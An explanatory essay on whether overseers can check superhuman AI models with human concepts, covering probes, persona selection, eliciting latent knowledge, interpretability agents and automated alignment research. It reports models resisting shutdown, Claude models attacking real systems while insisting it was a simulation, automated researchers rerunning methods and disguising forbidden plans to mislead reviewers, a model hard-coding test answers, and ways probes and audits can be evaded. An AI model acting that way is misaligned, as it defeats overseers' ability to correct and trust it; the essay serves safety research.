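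A description also has to be checkable, which is separate from being short. The Alzheimer's measurements are short, but checking them requires many more patients. A computer can check a Lean proof in full, even though the proof may be far too long for a person to understand. Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials showed that it does. Asimov Press discusses metformin in an essay claiming that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret, but the example suggests that they can. Asimov Press replies that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, but a drug proposed by a model could go through the same trials. The harder problem may be that there could be far more proposals than anyone has time to test, which the essay also raises.

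An easy, reliable way to check a result also makes trying to understand it less risky. A mathematician might spend five years on a 1,000-page proof and then find a fatal error on page 900. If Lean has already certified the proof, she knows before she starts that it is correct and can spend those years looking for a shorter version. A biologist who investigates why fragment length predicts Alzheimer's has no such assurance, because the pattern could disappear in the next group of patients.

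## Checking a superhuman model with human concepts

A mathematician can rely on a proof she doesn't understand if the proof checker Lean has certified it. No program can certify a model's honesty that way, but an overseer might still be able to check a model without understanding everything it has learned.

Suppose a model knows far more chemistry than any person and recommends a new catalyst. A chemist who wants to learn from the model has to understand why the catalyst works. An overseer may only want to know whether the model is lying about the catalyst and what it is trying to do. People already have the concepts of lying and trying, so the overseer can ask these questions without learning new chemistry. Likewise, a manager can discover from an employee's emails that he hid a failed experiment, even if she couldn't have run it herself.

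Checking a superhuman model with human concepts could work if the model represents "what I am saying is false" in much the same way whatever the subject. Researchers could find the concept vector using statements about geography, where they know the answers, and then use it to check statements about chemistry, where they don't. An overseer would learn that the model's claim about a catalyst is insincere without knowing what is wrong with the claim.

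An honest model can still be mistaken. An overseer may also want to know what will happen if a factory uses the catalyst, and for that she needs some of the model's chemistry translated into terms she understands. But if researchers could reliably tell whether a model is honest and what it intends, its alien concepts would be a much smaller problem for checking the model than for learning from it.

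### A familiar character with unfamiliar knowledge

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a reason to expect that a language model's honesty and intentions will stay readable. In pre-training, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict how texts continue. In one story, Linda might ask her ex-colleague David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, the model has to track what each of them knows and wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters a model can simulate personas. In post-training, the second phase, developers adjust the model on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". According to the paper, this mainly selects and refines one persona, so people can describe the Assistant's beliefs and goals in roughly human psychological terms.

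If that is right, the same system could have superhuman chemistry and a familiar character. Marks and colleagues give three reasons why this would help auditors:

1. Dangerous behaviour would come from traits that people recognise, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, so auditors would know what to look for.
2. The model would represent the Assistant's deception much as it represents deceptive people in its pre-training text. Researchers would therefore have plenty of examples for finding the concept.
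3. The trait would probably be active while the Assistant was acting on it, so a probe could detect it.

Emergent misalignment offers some evidence that a strange failure in a model can have a cause people can name. Training a model to write insecure code can also make it express a wish to harm people, although the training examples never mention harming anyone. Wang and colleagues studied versions of GPT-4o with this problem and found a feature that had become more active. Strengthening the feature increased the bad behaviour, and suppressing it reduced the behaviour. In pre-training text, the same feature was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

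Some evidence also suggests that post-training leaves most of a model's concepts unchanged. Sparse autoencoders trained on a model before post-training usually still work well afterwards, and in one study fewer than 1 percent of features were specific to the post-trained model. Those few features could still matter a great deal, because new features often relate to refusals and other behaviour that developers train deliberately. Marks and colleagues add that concepts carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers' tools would mostly find familiar concepts even if post-training had created many others.

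A bigger uncertainty is whether the Assistant is the only part of the system with goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own goals. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message instead of answering it. The user was flipping a coin to choose between a task that Claude likes and one that it dislikes. The model continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time, and with the other result 1 percent of the time. The preference persisted across many variants, while the same model before post-training treated the two results about equally. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to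 be writing. Marks and colleagues think each of the main views can explain this.

Their most useful example for an auditor is a hypothetical model that developers train to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies. Or, whenever the Olympics come up, it might switch to a sincere character whose knowledge stops in 2020. Both would mislead the user, but a probe for lying would detect only the first. An auditor relying on that probe would miss the second case because she was looking for the wrong human concept. She could still describe it in plain English as information that the model has but doesn't give.

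The persona selection model also applies only to systems that learned from human text. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so any goal-directed behaviour it has did not come from human characters. Language models may become more like AlphaZero in this respect as post-training grows, especially if developers train them on tasks that no human character could plausibly perform, such as running hundreds of factories directly. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the persona selection model becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they did not measure this. They think the persona selection model could become much less useful in future.

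### A diamond that only looks safe

Overseers may fail to get an answer even when their question is simple and the model has the information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary vault.

The vault holds a diamond and is full of machinery too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system runs it. The system relies on a predictor, which predicts what the camera will show next from what it has shown so far and a proposed series of actions. The system considers many series of actions and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people. But the video looks equally good if a thief has replaced the diamond with a convincing fake.

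To predict that video correctly, the predictor presumably had to compute that the diamond would be replaced. In this sense, it has the information that the diamond is gone. The owner only wants to know whether the diamond is still in the room, which involves no alien concepts.

One approach is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions. Researchers would train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues point out that this training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* reports what the predictor has worked out, in human terms. A *human simulator* reports what a person watching the predicted video would believe.

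| What happens | Video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first two kinds of case with confidence, and the reporters give the same answers on both. If people make labelling mistakes, training favours the wrong reporter. For example, if they label 10,000 videos and get 50 wrong, the human simulator can match all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 9,950.

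The linear probes described earlier are small reporters, and they face the same problem. Representing what people believe, as well as what is true, would help a language model predict text, because people write what they believe. A probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false might therefore pick up either. Which one it picked up would not matter for "Paris is in France", but it would matter a lot for a claim about a new catalyst that every chemist accepts and the model correctly represents as false.

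Christiano and colleagues consider many remedies and look for a case in which each one fails. For example, the person who plans the actions could supply the labels, since she knows things that someone watching the video doesn't. But a reporter could then simulate a more careful watcher who thinks of everything the planner might have done. That reporter would still fail on anything that no person understands. People could also use AI systems to improve their own understanding until they could label the hard cases. But training a network may take far less effort than science to find some kinds of knowledge, even if scientists have AI help. It is probably much easier to train a model that predicts how proteins fold than one that also explains why.

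Another remedy is to prefer the simpler reporter. A human simulator has to contain a description of how people reason, while a direct translator only needs definitions of a few human concepts in the predictor's terms. Suppose the description of human reasoning takes 1,000 pages. If the predictor represents the world as ordinary objects, defining "the diamond is in the room" might take one page, so the remedy favors the direct translator. If it represents the world as atoms, or as something stranger, defining the same statement might take 5,000 pages, so the remedy favors the human simulator.

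A translation into human concepts can exist even if the model has no concept of a diamond. A predictor might represent only what occupies each point in space, and a translator could still search those points for the diamond. But the further the model's concepts are from human ones, the longer the translation may become, and the less reason there is to expect training to find it. This is the strongest reason to think that alien concepts matter for checking as well as for learning.

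Christiano and colleagues show that a probe's excellent results on questions people can answer don't tell us what it will report on questions people can't answer. They wanted a method that would keep working however capable models become, so they rejected any method that failed in a case they could plausibly imagine. Their argument therefore doesn't show that real probes behave like human simulators, or how often.

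The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a check that requires less translation, because nobody would have to find the predictor's version of "diamond". Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was there, and explain how the predictor's calculations lead it to predict a diamond. In a new case, they would test whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction. A perfect fake would produce the same picture for a different reason, so the check should raise an alarm. However, the Center's researchers had no adequate definition of an explanation, and they thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would prove impossible. An alarm would also show only that something unusual had happened, and a cleaner who lifted the diamond and put it back might set it off too.

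### Dangers that nobody has named

Even if every probe worked as a direct translator, overseers would still have to decide what to probe for. Current safety tests look for deception, power-seeking, manipulation and other behaviour that people can describe in advance. This list may leave out distinctions that affect what a model does, which Pierucci and colleagues call a problem of construct completeness. For example, they suggest that a model might have a representation that combines oversight, uncertainty, the available tools and how close a task is to completion. That representation might reliably influence the model's actions without corresponding to fear, ambition or any other human motive.

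They agree that the familiar categories are still indispensable, and their point holds even if xeno-representations don't exist. For example, checking only for lying would miss the character who sincerely knows nothing about the Olympics, even though everybody can understand what went wrong in that case.

A familiar label can also cover several different things. Evaluation awareness means recognising that a situation is a test. It matters because a model may behave better in tests than elsewhere. Pierucci and colleagues describe evidence that recognising a test, saying so and acting differently because of it can vary partly independently of one another. Researchers can sometimes detect from a model's activity that it distinguishes tests from other situations, even when it says little about the difference. So a probe called "evaluation awareness" may measure only part of what the name suggests.

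One response is to ask about outcomes instead of motives. Overseers may be unable to list every motive that could lead a model to harm people, but they know what harm is. If a model predicts that its plan will injure someone, they could stop the plan whatever its motive. This gives them a much shorter list of things to check for. But "will this plan hurt anyone?" is the same sort of question as "is the diamond still in the room?", so overseers would depend more on a reporter that reports what the model knows rather than what they would have believed anyway.

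### What developers can read today

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for checking models from the inside because behaviour is poor evidence of honesty. A deceptive model would try to look honest. He wanted a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, along with many other problems. Developers would scan a model before and after trying to fix it, as doctors use MRI scans before and after treatment. He thought interpretability would probably reach this point within five to ten years, but worried that extremely capable AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

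Anthropic also ran an auditing game like the one Olah's team had used, in which a model had a planted flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task. Several teams found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but the teams knew that something was wrong, and people were sure to be able to describe the flaw because people had chosen it.

Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, researchers had found at most about 3 percent of the concepts in Sonnet.

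Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has become less hopeful about completely understanding models. His *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that current research will not produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, whether through interpretability or any other method. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he called for a collection of imperfect safeguards and said that finding deceptive AI "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), published that December, describes how his team had moved over the previous year from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress on specific tasks. The team now recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as probes and reading a model's written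 reasoning, and trying complicated ones only if those fail.

Wiblin summarises the more modest hope as picking up 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time. If the tools can detect deception, and each check independently misses it a tenth of the time, four checks will all miss it only once in 10,000 times. But more checks won't help if deception is among the tenth of concepts that the tools never detect. Combining different safeguards can help in that case, though only if they don't all miss the same concepts.

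Simple methods can be enough to answer a question about a model's intent. Some models had resisted being shut down while they worked on maths problems, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Nanda's colleague read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, and found that they seemed to be trying to finish the problems. He tested this by changing the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, and the resistance disappeared. The explanation that the models were confused about their instructions uses an ordinary human concept, and the experiment supported it much better than the chains of thought could have alone.

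Written reasoning can also be misleading. Nanda described models that gave contradictory answers when researchers asked which of two elements had the larger atomic number and then swapped their order in the question. The models produced a plausible argument each time and never mentioned the order, though it affected their answers.

Developers also look for specific concepts inside their models. Before releasing a model, Anthropic monitors probes for traits its researchers have chosen, including deception and evaluation awareness. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where adding a direction to the model's activity worked better than more complex methods. This shows that a human concept can be good enough to influence a model's behaviour, though the list of traits may still be incomplete.

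A harder test came in 2026, when Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. Pierucci and colleagues recount that the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't. If it had attacked only because it believed this, making the truth clearer should have stopped it, but that didn't reliably happen. Anthropic warned against inferring what Claude believed from its written reasoning alone. Looking inside the models gave weak evidence that some of their statements were more confident than their internal state, or inconsistent with it.

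The investigators asked a question in plain English, "did it believe this was a simulation?", and they knew which conversations to examine and what had gone wrong. They still got only weak evidence, which suggests that interpretability in mid-2026 was well short of Amodei's brain scan. The failure was fairly familiar, though. Anthropic concluded that another model in the investigation had reasoned toward a conclusion that let it continue the task, as people often do. This fits the persona selection model better than it fits an alien motive.

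Overseers can also have too much to read. After about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face in 2026, investigators had roughly 1,300 records of the agents' written reasoning, many of them extremely long. Pierucci and colleagues report that the amount of material made it hard to reconstruct what had happened.

### What a human concept has to do

A human concept can be good enough for checking a model that never uses it, as long as the answer can be worked out from what the model does represent. Most importantly, a probe for the concept must follow the model's information even when people would be fooled. Researchers can test this by hiding facts from the people who supply the labels. If the labellers are wrong about 200 cases, a probe that follows the model's information should get nearly all of them right, while one that follows what the labellers would believe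 should get nearly all of them wrong. The test is worth doing, but researchers can include only facts they know. For a catalyst that no chemist understands, they have to hope that the probe works as it did in the test.

The concept also has to be present whenever the danger is. A smoke alarm works even if nobody knows what is burning, but it won't detect carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler. Similarly, a probe for lying protects people only from models that mislead them by lying. An overseer could do better with a broader concept, such as "the model has information that would change our decision, and we don't have it". This covers the sincere character in the Olympics example as well as the liar, though examples for training the probe are probably harder to find.

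How good the concept has to be depends on how the overseer uses the result. If a probe for deception responds strongly, she has a reason to investigate, even if the probe misses many cases and nobody has a complete list of dangerous traits. If she wants to release the model because the probe doesn't respond, she needs evidence that the probe would have responded to deception about things she doesn't understand, and that the model couldn't cause serious harm without deception.

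## AI systems as interpreters for people

An overseer who doesn't understand a model's chemistry could ask another AI system for help. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the post that described Olah's curve, Hubinger gave this reply to the worry about superhuman models. He suggested that the curve's fall past human level is "just an artifact of using a human overseer". He thought interpretability might keep rising with an amplified overseer, or at least level off somewhere high.

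The reply is most convincing when the difficulty is how much there is to read. Olah pictured interpretability as turning a network back into code that people can read, and he expected the code might be as long as the Linux operating system's kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Someone who spent two seconds on each of 30 million lines, eight hours a day, would need nearly six years. Even if she understood every line, she would still need help finding the thousand that matter, and an AI system could provide it.

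If a concept is hard to grasp or a rule takes too long to apply, it matters what the AI system does for her. Suppose a model advises against a drug for certain patients, and a doctor wants to know why. An AI interpreter could do one of three jobs:

- **Teaching:** it works with the doctor until she can tell for herself which patients should avoid the drug.
- **Summarising:** it writes her a page about the pattern in blood tests that the model responds to.
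- **Judging:** it examines the model and tells her that the advice is sound.

Teaching preserves human understanding, because it succeeds only if the doctor comes to understand something. Summarising preserves some of it, since she learns roughly what the model does, but she can't tell whether the summary leaves out something important. Judging gives her only a verdict. If AI systems keep up with stronger models only by judging them, people will no longer understand those models, which was the original worry.

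### Teaching through conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should help people understand it by talking with them. As they talk, the model works out what the user knows and where she is confused, and uses this to decide what to explain next. It also offers explanations without waiting for her to ask the right question.

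One of their examples extends the AlphaZero study, in which grandmasters had to work out for themselves what a group of puzzles had in common. A language model with AlphaZero's knowledge could find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It could then set puzzles slightly beyond her ability and answer her questions about them. The example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiments.

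To test whether the user has understood a concept, Kim and colleagues would ask her to predict it on new examples. The concept is a function of the model's input and output, such as whether the model would rate an answer to a question as good. The user sees new questions and answers and guesses how the model would rate each answer. If her accuracy rises from 60 percent before the conversation to 80 percent afterwards, she has learned something about how the model rates answers. If nobody can query the concept directly, the researchers would instead measure whether she gets better at a task, such as playing chess.

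She could still score well for the wrong reason. Suppose the model's explanation leads her to believe that it favours flowery language, when it actually favours long answers. If most flowery answers in the test are also long, she will do well despite this false belief. The test therefore needs short flowery answers and long plain ones, which its designer has to think to include.

Kim and colleagues concede that conversation gives an incomplete picture of a model. A user learns only about what comes up, and a deceptive model could steer her away from the behaviour that matters. For high-stakes safety work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they think inspecting the model's internals may work better. They also suggest combining the two methods by altering part of a model while it explains itself, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would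 then have to keep its explanations consistent with changes it didn't control.

Results are also hard to reproduce because each conversation depends on the person. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in students during development. But models can share meanings that people would not guess, as Gemma and Gemini did with "lack", so a lesson that works on a stand-in might fail with a person.

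Teaching in this way also gives up the protection against manipulation that Byrnes saw in microscope AI, because a good teacher has to predict how a student will react to each explanation. An AI system that can identify exactly what a user misunderstands can use that information to mislead her as easily as to correct her.

### Agents that investigate other models

In 2023, GPT-4 wrote each explanation of a neuron from a fixed set of examples. Newer systems let an AI agent choose its own experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes agents that propose competing explanations of a feature and test them with prompts designed to tell them apart. The resulting explanations were more specific and easier to prove wrong than labels written in one pass, so a person reading them has a clearer claim to check.

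Evaluating such an agent is harder. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 explain what individual components of language models do. The agent read some experimental results, wrote three to five hypotheses, chose further experiments, and repeated this until it settled on an answer, using about 14 tool calls per component. On six tasks that experts had already analysed, its explanations looked competitive with theirs, but so did those of a simpler system that was given one fixed set of results and answered once.

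Some of this success may have come from Claude recalling published results. In one task, a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When the researchers asked Claude about this task, it listed the model's components and their published roles without running any experiments. Claude hadn't mentioned this prior knowledge during its analysis, and most of its explanations didn't use the original paper's terms, so a reader could easily have mistaken them for new discoveries.

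Haklay and colleagues then mixed scrambled data into the experimental results. The agent's accuracy barely changed at first but dropped substantially once scrambled data made up more than about 70 percent of the mixture. So the agent was using the evidence, though perhaps along with what it remembered.

The experts weren't always right either. They had described one component as attending to the previous token, but in 150 new texts that token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time. An agent that disagrees with the experts may have found a mistake of theirs, but someone who can't do the analysis herself will struggle to tell.

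In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in models so they would know the correct answers. The behaviours included flattering users and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They combined two methods of training in each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and finished with ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

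| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that has the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that has the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A helper that makes the model's answers begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| A tool that pushes the model's activity along an "honesty" direction | 22.3% |

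None of the three most successful tools uses the model's internals. The five tools that do gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained on documents about their behaviour and given the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models given the stronger training. Barez and colleagues likewise report that activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activity in words, have not clearly helped interpretability agents.

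Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The honesty tool often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating them.

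Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent might use the same tools much better. But the success rates overstate how much the agent would help an overseer, who would have to work out which of its ten guesses, if any, was correct.

### Researchers that run themselves

Anthropic has also tested agents that choose their own research ideas, with an automatic score to judge the results. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on a small version of the problem of supervising superhuman models, in which a weak model had to teach a strong one. A score of 0 meant the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days of work on existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days.

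The agents' best method scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding problems it hadn't been developed for, but it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The agents had apparently exploited something particular to the small models.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported a larger study. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Their job was to change how models behave, not to explain what goes on inside them. For each failure, five agents invented training methods, tried them on a small model, and measured how much of the gap to a perfect score they closed:

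fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half its gap to 1.0. The agents aimed to maximize the geometric mean of this fraction over several benchmarks, so a method had to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. On deception, the average over several runs was 85 percent, while methods from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent on average. This comparison favours the agents because the researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

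Choosing the best of so many attempts also inflates the score. If 150 methods were equally good and each measurement had a random error of about 5 points, the top method would look about 13 points better than it was. But the best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so luck can't explain the whole improvement.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. This experiment is closer to what an amplified overseer would need, since the helper was weaker than the model it worked on. But the two models were nearly equal in capability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index, so we can learn little from the experiment about much weaker helpers.

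Another version of the study has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). This title fits the results better, because the agents could improve only what people already knew how to measure. An alien concept that no benchmark covers would not have affected their scores.

The agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to rerun. Chen and colleagues therefore required a "mini-paper" for each, explaining the method and the reasons for trying it. The agent had to write this before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. An AI monitor then rejected any paper that differed from the code in an important way. People can read what an agent tried, but they rely on another AI system to confirm that the description is accurate.

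Another monitor, also using Opus 4.8, found 39 cases of cheating. In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by disguising a forbidden plan. The agents' written reasoning often revealed the cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, but warns that future models may not reveal their intentions so readily.

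### When a convincing answer is wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that even honest agents could give people a false sense of safety. Their main concern is research that people are bad at judging. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of. Suppose 100 reports contain 20 errors and reviewers notice 15. Training might remove only those 15, and reviewers would then find nothing wrong with any report, although five errors remained.

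Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In one example from Bowkis and colleagues, an agent tests whether a model is scheming and saves the test in a file called "scheming_test", which reveals the test to the model. That mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it. A safety argument that rests on concepts people don't have would be much worse, because the overseer would have as much trouble understanding her interpreter as she had understanding the model.

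More evidence may not help much, because many reports can share a single mistake. Suppose an overseer initially thinks a model is as likely to be scheming as not. She then reads ten reports, each of which she takes to be twice as likely if the model is honest than if it is scheming. If the reports are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and are worthless, it falls only to about 5 percent. Reports written by copies of one model are especially likely to share a mistake.

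Errors could also build up over time. Bowkis and colleagues discuss plans in which each generation of AI systems helps to establish that the next one is safe. If each step has a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that ten steps in a row are all right is about 60 percent.

Hubinger may be right that an amplified overseer could get good answers about models far beyond human level. But if the overseer can't follow the reasons for those answers, she can rely on them only as far as she has grounds to trust the interpreter. Anthropic warns that automated research could eventually become an "alien science" that people struggle to verify, though its researchers can still understand what their agents do.

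### Claims that people can check for themselves

An overseer doesn't need to trust an interpreter whose claims she can easily test. Suppose an agent reports that a model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. She can send the model ten bad essays as an ordinary user, send them again while claiming to work at Anthropic, and compare the replies. This test takes a few minutes, but an agent that had only ordinary chat with the model rarely discovered the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues observe that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but hard to come up with the right hypothesis. Machine-checked proofs are an extreme example, because a computer can verify a proof that was very hard to find.

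Some claims about a model's internals are also easy to check. If an agent claims that two components do the same job, researchers can give one component the other's weights, and the model's output should hardly change if the claim is right. Haklay and colleagues tried this test on different groupings of components. The experts' groups did much better than random ones, and the agent's groups usually fell in between. The test doesn't require a published explanation, so an agent can't pass it just by remembering one.

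A claim that nothing is wrong is much harder to check. Suppose half of all models have a hidden behaviour, and an investigator finds it 58 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, there is still a 30 percent chance that the model has a hidden behaviour. On the models hardest to audit in *AuditBench*, the average success rate was only 22 percent. At that rate, finding nothing would lower the chance from 50 percent to 44 percent.

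Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI assistance on questions that are hard for ordinary people but easy for experts. For example, people with no medical training could use an AI system to judge medical claims, and researchers could compare their answers with doctors'. This would test Hubinger's reply quite directly, especially if it also measured how often people accepted wrong answers that sounded convincing. Even a good result would not show whether the same help works on questions no expert can answer.

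### Asking the model directly

The best tools in *AuditBench* worked without examining the model's internals, so perhaps people could just ask a model what they want to know. This often makes sense for questions about the world. A linguist can ask a language model what determines the choice between two near-synonyms, then check its answer against real sentences. People can therefore already learn by conversation part of what Olah imagined learning from a microscope version of Google Translate.

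Models are less reliable when describing themselves. Kim and colleagues point out that models have little insight into why they do well on some tasks and badly on others, and may not know that they handle long texts poorly. When asked, a model can also fail to report information it has, as Qwen3-8B did with writers' native languages.

The successful tools in *AuditBench* made the model write in situations where its training not to confess had less effect. For example, when a model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to the hidden favouritism. But on the most resistant models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 points, whether or not it examined the model's internals. Researchers had planted these behaviours through narrow training, which may make them easier to find than problems that develop on their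 own.

Examining a model's internals is still useful for checking its explanations of its own decisions. Suppose a model's stated reason for rejecting a catalyst is that it is toxic. Researchers can find the concept vector for toxicity, suppress activity along it, and ask again. If the model now accepts the catalyst, its explanation has some support. If it still rejects the catalyst, either the explanation was incomplete or the researchers suppressed the wrong vector, and they can test the vector on familiar poisons to find out which.
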